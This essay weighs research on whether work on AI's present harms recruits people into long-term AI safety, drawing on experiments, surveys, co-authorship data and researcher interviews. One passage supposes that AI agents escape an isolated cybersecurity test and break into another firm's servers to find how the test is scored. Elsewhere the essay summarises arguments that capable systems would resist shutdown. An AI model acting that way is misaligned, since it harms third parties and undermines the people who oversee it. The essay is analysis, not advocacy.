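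Papers that engaged closely with the other field were often about whose values an AI system should follow. About 30 per cent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged papers. In some of the confrontational papers, researchers questioned whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target for alignment. None of the bridging or confrontational papers addressed technical robustness, a topic of 20 per cent of the disengaged papers. This counts against the idea that engineers will cross between the fields because the technical problems are the same. The problems may still be the same, but researchers who write about both fields mostly discuss other topics.

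Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend more critical bridging, but only on research problems. For instance, researchers in both fields doubt that standard tests of AI systems measure what they are meant to, and could work out together what would count as good evidence. They could also study how one field's safeguards affect the other's concerns, since methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not propose merging the communities or their moral outlooks. They say this might be neither feasible nor desirable, because separate groups can follow independent lines of inquiry. They would count it as a success if a fairness researcher worked on a shared problem and stayed in fairness.

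### What headlines about one danger do to concern about the other

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument on individuals. Its three online experiments, run in 2024, included 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for gender and political ideology. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

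Three of the four groups of participants read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

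The following changes are for people who read the existential headlines, in points relative to the control group. The p-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. A difference is usually treated as more than chance if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
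| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other ratings should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this drop. Its estimate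 was slightly positive, and the p-value before adjustment (0.45) implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

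Testing the gateway claim requires the opposite comparison, between the existential concerns of people who read about immediate harms and those of the control group. The experiments included both groups, and Hoes and Gilardi plotted their average ratings for the third experiment. But the distraction argument was about existential headlines, and their article discusses only the effects of those headlines. They have published their data, so someone could fairly easily estimate how the immediate-harm headlines affected existential concern. Until then, the study is evidence against one kind of competition but almost no evidence for or against the gateway claim. A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* noticed this, and wanted to see research in the other direction before believing that near-term concerns leave existential ones intact.

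The two directions probably differ. An AI that could escape human control could presumably also spread misinformation or put people out of work, so a story about losing control of AI makes those harms more believable. This fits the first experiment, in which existential headlines also raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms. A story about a biased hiring model does not suggest that AI could overpower anybody. It might even make AI look inept, or lower readers' estimate of the risk, as weak evidence did in the experiments by Fernbach and his colleagues. On the other hand, participants initially thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones, so their ratings of existential risks had more room to rise.

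Even a clear result in the right direction would only cover ratings people gave after reading five headlines. Another commenter thought the finding might hold only for people with a superficial interest, since those firmly in one camp often dismiss the other. If so, it may not apply to many of the people long-term safety might recruit from near-term ethics, because they are already in a camp.

### Surveys that ask about both

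Every participant in the third experiment rated both kinds of risk. They thought AI was less capable of causing existential risks than immediate ones, and less likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two similarly. Using statistical analysis, Hoes and Gilardi also found that the two sets of answers reflected distinct concerns, not just a general attitude to AI.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In several polls, including this one, a steady 60 per cent or so said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. So most people express a long-term concern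 when a pollster raises it, but few treat AI as a pressing problem.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The team, who work for campaign and policy organisations, recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to create public demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Like Hoang's plan, this relies on present harms to get useful work out of people who need never worry about extinction. The study gives little support for campaigning on fairness in particular, since the team list AI bias, along with human extinction, among the subjects that may seem abstract to most people.

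Internet search data from Trippenbach and colleagues give a rough indication of whether one concern spreads to the other. In August 2025, newspapers covered cases in which people had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, rose. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low since the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers report no similar rise. News of a present harm thus seems to have made people curious about regulation but not about extinction. But few people would search for "AI extinction" even if they were worried about it, and a few months is a short time for a concern to spread.

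Experts have mixed priorities too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, 12.5 per cent of them would have picked each kind. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5), disinformation (22.1), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 each). These risks do not divide neatly into near-term and long-term concerns, and none was chosen by even a third of the experts. The format also makes the concerns compete, because someone equally worried about ten risks can name only three.

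These totals don't show whether the people who worry about bias are the same people who worry about catastrophe. To show that, pollsters would need to report how the two answers correlate across respondents. Even a strong correlation could have another cause. In the five-country survey, women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. If they are also more worried about losing control of AI, the two concerns would correlate without either causing the other. Pollsters could at least find out which concern came first by questioning the same people several times.

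### When misalignment is a present harm

Many people who worry about catastrophe now expect very capable AI within a few years, which changes how the two concerns compete. Someone who thought AGI was fifty years away could suggest that a student spend a few years on fairness first, but someone who expects it in five has much less use for such a slow introduction. However, present systems now also give people more to discuss. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, an analysis of LessWrong posts, found that discussion there turned towards tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. Most contributors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the forum had not split into camps. People evidently can hold both concerns, although these contributors had mostly started from the long-term one.

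Misalignment in present systems could also do harm directly. For example, an AI company might give its agents a cybersecurity test on machines it has tried to isolate from the internet. The agents could find a way out and break into another firm's servers to look for information on how the test is scored.

In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, such an attack would involve current capabilities and have immediate effects, so it would count as a near-term harm. Yet it is more like the cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it will find no mess than like a biased hiring model. Unlike the robot, the agents interfere with somebody else's computers.

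Someone who came to long-term safety through such an incident would have less to imagine than someone who came from fairness work, because the agents in it would already have made plans and got around restrictions. A commenter on the EA Forum made a similar point, writing that disasters in cybersecurity or propaganda were becoming easier to imagine, which made existential risk easier to imagine too.

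A sceptic could still reasonably reply that the agents were taking a hacking test, so the designers had asked for much of the behaviour, and that the fault may lie in how the company isolated them. If the company then contained the agents and improved its tests, that would fit Shlegeris's default argument, although the harm would have come first. Such an incident would not show that people must fail to contain a more capable system. A security engineer could study it closely and decide to build better isolation for tests without becoming more worried about extinction.

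A fairness researcher might instead ask who approved the test, what the AI company owed to a firm that had never agreed to take part, and whether outsiders would learn of the attack without an investigation. These are questions about accountability, the area of ethics research that Critch rated most useful for preventing extinction. Her training would help her pursue them, and she might end up working with people from AI safety.

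If a fairness researcher moved into alignment a few months after a widely reported attack, it would be hard to say why. Her years in fairness might have prepared her for the move, or the attack might have persuaded her, as it persuaded people who had never thought about bias. A researcher could compare how often fairness researchers, security engineers and other machine-learning researchers moved into alignment after reading the same news. If the fairness researchers moved no more often than the others, the attack would be the better explanation.

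## Evidence on whether researchers move from one field to the other

If near-term AI ethics work recruits people into long-term safety, some researchers should have moved from one to the other. Krakovna (2018), an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to expect few of them in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website. She was answering people who called superintelligence a distraction from problems like algorithmic bias. She didn't think the two fields competed for staff, because long-term safety was still so small that it had taken a negligible number of researchers from elsewhere, and because the two sets of problems "often attract different kinds of people". She thought people who care mainly about social justice would probably work on bias, and those who care mainly about the long-term future would probably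 work on superintelligence.

Krakovna meant this as reassurance, but if people choose a field because of what they already value, it also follows that a few years of work on bias won't lead many of them to work on superintelligence. She gave no figures, and people's values can change after they choose. She also thought that both fields benefit when AI researchers make a habit of caring about social impact, and that habit could lead some people to switch fields.

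### Who publishes with whom

Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* has the most data on contact between researchers in the two fields. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then had a language model discard any that weren't mainly about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They classified authors in the same way, using all of each person's papers.

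| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors of two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Among researchers with two or more papers, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties were between people in the same category. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, probably because it either counts ties between two mixed authors as in-group or excludes mixed authors. On each of these measures, most collaboration stays within a field.

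The bottom row of the table makes the division look less complete. It shows that 2,328 people, just over half of those who published more than once, had used the vocabulary of both fields. They would include anyone who wrote about fairness in 2020 and deceptive AI in 2024, as well as anyone who moved in the opposite direction or always worked on both. They would also include someone interested only in explaining how models reach decisions, because "transparency" is on the ethics list and "interpretability" is on the safety list.

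Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0 per cent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 per cent for 88.1 per cent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels randomly among the same authors, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and the division between ethics and safety adds only slightly to their importance.

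A different test gives better evidence of a gap. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The difference is partly because ethics researchers are thinly connected in general, since only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics were that close.

These figures can't show whether anyone changed field, because Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers into one network. If 200 ethics researchers had moved into safety in 2023 and then written only with their new colleagues, the network would show 200 mixed authors with many ties to safety. It would look the same if they had all moved from safety to ethics.

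Because the papers are dated, somebody could count how many researchers who published only on ethics in 2020 and 2021 had published on safety by 2025, and do the same for those who started in safety. If the two rates were equal, near-term ethics would be no more likely to lead researchers into safety than safety would be to lead them into ethics. The method would still miss anyone who left academic publishing for a company or a charity. It would also need a narrower definition of safety, because the keyword list includes jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and safety filters. A fairness researcher who starts to study how users get chatbots to produce racist jokes would count as a recruit to safety, although she is still working on present harms.

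The boundaries of the fields also move. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Several interviewees thought that research was shifting from hypothetical problems towards interactions between AI systems and people. Safety has also broadened in response to its critics, and now includes more work on governance and whole systems. A researcher who has studied people's emotional dependence on software for ten years may therefore now be working in AI safety, even though her subject and views haven't changed. The survey recorded each person's primary area but did not track moves between areas. It found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less than others do, which is a reason to doubt that they pick up new concerns from colleagues in ethics.

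### How people say they entered AI safety

Asking AI safety researchers directly could show whether they came through near-term ethics. People who want the field to grow have run several surveys of its members. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a post on the EA Forum, draws on such surveys to help increase the supply of researchers. In the comments, the organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of hackathons, offered to share more data privately. They had asked participants about their attitudes to AI safety before and after an event, and had asked 70 people in depth about arguments for AI risk, which they described as "basically, 'what converted you'".

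A survey of people who entered long-term AI safety can measure how many had previously worked on bias or privacy, but not whether that work made them more likely to enter. If 10 per cent of entrants had a background in near-term ethics, compared with 2 per cent of similar machine-learning researchers, that would suggest near-term work recruits people. If the second figure were 20 per cent, it would suggest the work puts them off. Finding that figure would require surveying people outside the field. Entrants may also remember the book or friend that persuaded them AI could kill everyone, but forget a course that made them receptive to the idea three years earlier.

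In *The Case for AI Safety isn't AGI*, Chen describes in detail a change of mind about whether AI safety work matters. Chen was new to the field and found its problems technically interesting, but doubted that the work mattered because AGI seemed improbable and far away. Then a friend described someone getting around the safeguards of a publicly available language model and using it to help make a biological weapon. Chen knew that there are people who would do this, and they would need only a capable model, not AGI. Chen now thinks advocates should stress such dangers when they talk to the public.

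Chen's story supports part of the gateway claim, since a nearer, more tangible danger persuaded Chen after arguments about AGI had failed. But that danger was a biological weapon, which could kill on a scale that people in long-term safety already worry about. Chen therefore didn't have to move from concern about a moderate harm, such as a biased hiring model, to concern about catastrophe. Chen was also already reading alignment research at the time of the conversation, and might have been persuaded anyway.

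### Changes of cause within effective altruism

The effective altruism movement has better records of people changing their priorities, although few of those people began with near-term AI ethics. Hurford and Barnett (2017) compared 184 people's answers to the movement's 2015 and 2017 surveys, and counted how many had started or stopped rating each cause as a top or near-top priority.

| Cause | Started | Stopped | Net change |
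|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 36 people (19.57%) | 7 people (3.8%) | +29 |
| Global poverty | 9 people (4.89%) | 17 people (9.24%) | −8 |

Of the 43 people who changed their view of AI, 36 rated it more highly, which would be very surprising if they had been equally likely to change in either direction. Most of those 36 did so without lowering their rating of poverty. The table shows that 17 people stopped rating poverty highly, so even if all of them were among the 36, that leaves 19 who didn't.

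A later survey, Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, had more respondents but weaker data. It asked whether people now favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined, and 42 per cent of the 1,944 who answered did. Of those who had changed, 57 per cent had started with global poverty and 54 per cent had moved towards the long-term future. The answers relied on memory, and the question didn't ask which cause people favoured now, so the researchers inferred it from other answers. Someone who had gone from nuclear war to AI might therefore count as moving towards the long-term future, despite having been concerned with it from the beginning.

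Both surveys miss people who left. A donor who stopped reading the movement's websites in 2016, disgusted by its interest in AI, probably didn't fill in the 2017 survey. Deeply involved members also give AI a higher priority than less involved ones, and according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, involvement is by far the best predictor of which causes somebody favours. Involvement may change people's minds, or people who already worry about AI may get more involved while the others drift away. Similarly, members who had joined by 2013 favoured poverty as a cause less than newer members did, but Hurford and Barnett could not tell whether the earlier members had changed their minds or had always been less interested.

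The effective altruism figures are a poor guide to near-term ethics. People join effective altruism expecting to compare causes and perhaps to change theirs, but a fairness researcher has made no such commitment and may find the comparison offensive. Giving AI a higher rating on a form is also far easier than changing field.

The poverty work itself probably did not turn people towards AI. A great many people work for aid charities or donate to them, and nobody has suggested that they tend to end up in alignment. Those who did change belonged to a movement that told them, through its leaders and websites, that AI was important. The equivalent in near-term ethics would be a workshop on fairness attended by alignment researchers. If such a workshop produced recruits, that would be evidence that meeting alignment researchers draws people into the field, but it would not show that ordinary work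 on fairness does.

### Careers that could count for either side

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, looks like an example of someone whose near-term ethics work led him to long-term safety. He helped start the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, led an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022, and worked on biases that could lead to discrimination. In 2023 he began to warn that AI might escape human control and threaten humanity's existence.

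In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio does not credit the ethics work for his move into long-term AI safety. He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that AI with the wrong objective could be disastrous. He understood the argument but did not take it to heart. He still expected AI to turn out well with some adjustments, such as regulations against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.

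ChatGPT changed Bengio's view. He looked for its mistakes at first and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language, and GPT-4 then seemed clearly better at reasoning. He had also been working for over two years on a method he thought might supply some of the reasoning such models lacked. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI was between 5 and 20 years away. He signed an open letter asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

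By this account, Bengio did ethics work for about five years while believing that catastrophe was remote. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, he remembers realising earlier that AI for online advertising could also be used to influence political opinions, but it took him ten years to sound the alarm. His ethics work may have delayed his change of mind about catastrophe, if it reassured him that regulation was dealing with the dangers.

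Near-term ethics work may still lead some researchers into long-term AI safety. By the time ChatGPT appeared, Bengio had spent years discussing the social effects of AI with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities, which may have made it easier for him than for others to accept that his own research could do harm. He might not have noticed this influence, and he warns that his thinking is probably biased. But many people moved into AI safety without any such preparation. Scott Aaronson came from quantum computing, and Chen came through an interest in the technical problems.

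Bengio was also primarily a computer scientist who took up ethics alongside his research, so he is closer to the engineers among Baum's presentists than to the people who go to fairness conferences. Some prominent researchers who have built careers on studying AI's present harms have publicly opposed long-term safety. Timnit Gebru co-authored *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known study of how commercial systems that classify faces by gender perform for different groups of people. She later wrote a *Wired* article titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", which Roytburg and Miller cite as an example of the distraction argument. They also cite Sasha Luccioni's widely circulated 2023 TED talk, *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*.

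Gebru and Luccioni had certainly heard of long-term safety and were not recruited, but this doesn't show that a weak argument put them off. In her title, Gebru objects to a movement and its influence, which she could do however good the arguments were. We could count either researcher as a case of repulsion only if we knew she had once been open to the subject. If she had thought it misguided from the start, her career would fit Krakovna's prediction better, because the two fields would have attracted different people.

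### Names on open letters

Open letters are an easy place to look for people who have moved between the fields, because the signatories are public. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Almost half worked at Anthropic, and most of the others at OpenAI or Google.

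At least a few signatories have some connection with near-term ethics. Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, is known for work on harms to people who use AI systems or live among them, and Bo and colleagues cite her frameworks for classifying such harms. Dee Cattle lists their job at Google as research strategist for "Ethics & Safety", and Piotr Mirowski works there on "AI and Society". Krakovna also signed, but she was already working on long-term safety.

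Their signatures are weak evidence of whether they have come to worry about extinction. The statement never mentions extinction, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the statement for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Weidinger's public comment is about governance, safety and whether AI will serve the public interest, all of which a near-term ethics researcher could have written about years ago. Some signatories doubt the proposal itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he would prefer a plan to a panic, although he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good.

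The absence of other ethics researchers among the signatories is even weaker evidence, because only employees of leading AI companies could sign. A university researcher who studies biased hiring models could not have signed even if she had wanted to.

Letters open to a wider range of people have a different problem. Fortune (2025) lists some of the people who signed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, including Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. It notes that another signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, had recently criticised Meta's AI products, so he expressed a near-term concern before signing a statement about a long-term one. But with more than a thousand signatories from so many backgrounds, a few such sequences would occur by chance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from whole organisations. They include the Center for Humane Technology,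 which is best known for criticising manipulative social media, Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, and several trade unions and religious groups. Stix and Maas had this kind of agreement in mind, in which nobody has to adopt anyone else's reasons.

A researcher could learn more from the *Pacing the Frontier* list by looking up each named signatory's early publications. If, for example, 6 per cent of them had published at a conference on AI ethics, compared with 3 per cent of colleagues at the same companies who did not sign, people with that background would be more likely to support the statement. This would not show whether their ethics work had led them to support it.

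### What the same people would have done otherwise

The careers, surveys and letters all leave out what the same people would have done without near-term work. A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the share of near-term ethics researchers who later move into long-term safety. Let *a* be the share of those same people who would have moved if they had worked on something else. The effect of near-term work is *m* − *a*, but instead of *a* a study can observe only *c*, the share who move from some other group, such as researchers in computer vision. The comparison it makes is

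*m* − *c* = (*m* − *a*) + (*a* − *c*).

The last bracket is the difference between the two groups that would have existed anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 per cent of ethics researchers and 3 per cent of vision researchers move into long-term safety, a gap of 5 points. If people who choose ethics are unusually worried about what AI does to society, perhaps 6 per cent of them would have moved without doing near-term work, so the work added only 2 points. If Krakovna is right that people who choose ethics care less about the distant future, perhaps only 1 per cent would have moved, and the work added 7 points. It is also possible that 9 per cent would have moved without it, in which case near-term work lowered the share by 1 point, even though ethics researchers still moved more often than vision researchers.

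Someone who began in AI ethics in 2018 and moved to long-term safety in 2023 made the move just after ChatGPT appeared, when many other people were also starting to worry about AI. The comparison group has to cover the same years, or the study will attribute the effect of ChatGPT to the ethics work.

A fellowship in near-term ethics with more good applicants than places would allow a fairer comparison. Applicants who were narrowly accepted should be very similar to those who were narrowly rejected, so if more of the accepted group later entered long-term safety, the fellowship would be a plausible reason. Universities that made an AI ethics course compulsory could compare students from just before and just after the change, who didn't choose whether to take it.

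Researchers would need large samples because so few people enter long-term AI safety. Suppose that 2 per cent of computer science students would enter the field anyway, and that a compulsory course doubled this to 4 per cent, an enormous effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need to follow roughly 1,100 students who took the course and 1,100 who did not, probably for several years. If a weekend workshop with 30 participants produced one excellent recruit, researchers would still learn almost nothing about whether workshops work. The organisers could instead count applications to a safety course, which would come sooner and in larger numbers, but some applicants would never work in the field.

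## Evidence on which arguments persuade sceptics and which put them off

Career records show who moved into long-term safety, but they miss people whom a bad argument put off beforehand. The closest evidence about those people comes from studies of how AI researchers or other sceptics reacted when shown a case for long-term risk. It is easy to conclude wrongly from these studies that an argument put people off, because a bad reaction can mean several things.

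Researchers need to measure four outcomes separately when someone hears a weak argument for AI safety: finding it weak, staying unconvinced, becoming less open to later arguments, and giving up on working in AI safety. Suppose a computer vision researcher hears a lecturer say that biased classifiers show AI will one day destroy us. If she finds the argument weak or stays unconvinced of the danger, the field is no worse off. It is worse off if the lecture makes her less willing to consider a better argument next year, or if she had been planning to work on AI safety and now drops the idea. Only these last two outcomes are repulsion, and they are evidence that weak arguments repel people only if the argument caused them.

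*How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes a bad first encounter with the subject that did not put the writer off for good. As a 25-year-old computer science student, the writer joined a role-playing game in which another player played an AI. The organisers explained afterwards that the game came from a real thought experiment, meant to show that an AI smarter than humans could talk its way out of any container. The student thought the experiment was "kind of useless" and that nobody would ever have to worry about such a thing. By 2022 the writer was a data scientist at an effective altruism career club, sitting with someone about to start a fellowship in AI governance. However, someone whom the game had put off for good would have been unlikely to write about it.

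### Which readings researchers preferred

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers chosen at random from people who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Gates and Burns ranked eight introductions, and "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first on all three questions. Gates's talk on what AI researchers think of AI and Sam Bowman's essay for people who work on language models came next overall. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although both are popular among effective altruists. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers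 preferred technical material written for them, usually by people in their own field, over philosophical material. In written comments, some researchers objected to the emphasis on fear or existential risk, and some wanted less speculation and more empirical evidence.

The introductions differed in what they claimed as well as in how they argued, so this result may not favour starting with present systems. In the discussion under *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, a commenter observed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas one who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field of research. Another pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. Gates agreed that the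 content differed and said there were no data on what researchers thought after reading each kind.

The writers' reputations may also have mattered. One commenter suspected that researchers call a claim insightful when it comes from somebody they respect and "speculative" when it comes from a stranger, and suggested showing the same essays under different names. Gates thought status was probably important but doubted there would be time or money for that test. Cotra's essay was not popular even though it is about modern deep learning, so writing about current technology was not enough. All eight pieces were introductions to AI safety, so we can't tell from the ranking how researchers would have rated an argument from biased algorithms. At most, a low rating shows that somebody found an argument weak or disliked it. Nobody checked whether researchers who disliked Carlsmith's talk were less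 willing to read anything else.

Some commenters disagreed about whether a gentle introduction is a good idea. One suggested starting with claims that fit a researcher's existing views, so that she would think about the subject herself and be more receptive to arguments about existential risk a few months or a year later. She might even reinvent those arguments. Another commenter was "pretty scared" by this, and worried that people would choose arguments for being convincing rather than true. The first replied that nobody should say anything untrue, and that they would be happy for opponents to use the same method on them. Both were guessing about the effect. Gates and Burns could have tested it by sending all 28 researchers a direct argument six months later and comparing the responses of those who had liked Steinhardt's posts with those of the others, although 28 people would have been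 far too few to settle the matter.

### Ninety-seven conversations and a follow-up

Gates had already interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes these interviews and an attempt to predict which would have lasting effects. Gates picked 92 of the researchers from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and the other five came from recommendations.

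Gates put two direct arguments to the researchers. The alignment argument is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The shutdown argument is that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. For each argument, 55 researchers said at some point that it was valid. Forty never accepted the alignment argument, and 36 never accepted the shutdown argument. Many of the objections resembled Shlegeris's default argument that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, or would catch problems in testing. Other researchers pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen said that people misusing AI was a bigger problem.

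The answers also varied by field. For each argument, the table shows the share of researchers in some of the larger fields who never called it valid. A researcher could belong to more than one field.

| Field | Researchers | Never accepted the alignment argument | Never accepted the shutdown argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term safety and related | 17 | 18% | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 30% | 42% |
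| Deep learning | 25 | 35% | 32% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 57% | 47% |
| Language processing | 11 | 58% | 45% |

The near-term category includes privacy, fairness and ethical AI, so these figures are unusually direct evidence of how people in or close to near-term ethics respond to long-term arguments. People in this category accepted the arguments more often than people in vision or language processing did. This could be because near-term work makes people receptive or because receptive people choose near-term work. The category also covers security, interpretability and the few interviewees who already worked on long-term safety. Their inclusion makes the group look more receptive than near-term researchers alone would.

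Six people said in their interviews that they worked on near-term safety, meaning subjects such as robustness, privacy and fairness. Only one of the six rejected the alignment argument, and only one rejected the shutdown argument. But none of them expected AGI within 50 years, so they could agree that such a system would be dangerous and still see no reason to change jobs.

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 per cent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had led them to do something new in their work. These answers are better evidence than an opinion given straight after a reading, but Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed, so a researcher who had become more dismissive could also have answered yes.

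Of the 47 respondents who had called the alignment argument valid, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, which implies about 60 per cent among the other 35. Perhaps the unconvinced respondents found the conversation interesting, or some came away with firmer objections. The difference could also easily be due to chance in a group this small. The 95 per cent reply rate suggests that the interviews had not offended many people, though the email also asked for permission to publish their transcripts, which gave anyone with strong feelings about publication a reason to reply.

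Researchers' answers in the interviews were a poor guide to what they did next. Thirteen had said they might be interested in working on alignment, usually if they could learn more or find a specific question. Eleven of them answered the question about new actions, and none had taken any. All 12 who reported doing something new had either said in the interview that they would not work on alignment or given no answer. Any annoyance researchers expressed may also be a poor guide to their later actions.

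Some of the uninterested researchers said they would need to see examples of these risks in current systems. That supports introducing the subject with present systems, but a biased hiring model would probably not have satisfied them, because they wanted to see a system pursue the wrong objective or resist correction.

The interviews have serious gaps as evidence about what puts researchers off. Gates tended not to ask researchers who had rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, and avoided asking those who seemed frustrated whether they had changed their minds. Their answers are the ones most needed to study what puts people off. One person, who knew what each interviewee had said, also did most of the sorting of answers into categories. Every interviewee heard the arguments, so nobody knows how many of the 82 would have changed their beliefs over those months without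 hearing them.

### Sceptics within effective altruism

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 effective altruists who either thought AGI could not plausibly lead to human extinction or thought their movement overrated AI safety. He recruited them through the movement's online groups. Most fit the definition of a sceptic well, because 90 per cent had spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. Trötzmüller himself believed the risk this century was substantial, and the interviews did not change his mind much.

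Several of the sceptics wanted evidence from existing systems. One had heard plenty of big arguments and wanted to know what had already gone wrong, and what unexpected results people had got from GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. Another thought the movement should worry less about AGI and more about targeted advertising and the way Facebook had divided society. The first might have accepted a well-documented failure as evidence about AGI. The second already saw near-term harms as a reason to worry less about AGI, so more information about them might only have strengthened the objection.

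Trötzmüller decided to do the interviews after casual conversations with other effective altruists. He says some of the sceptics among them relied on arguments that had already been convincingly refuted, but had not come across the refutation and had "stopped thinking about it". This is the closest he comes to describing people who were less open to later arguments. But he judged the refutations as someone who accepted their conclusion. These people may also have stopped because they thought they had a good objection, which can happen after a strong argument as well as a weak one.

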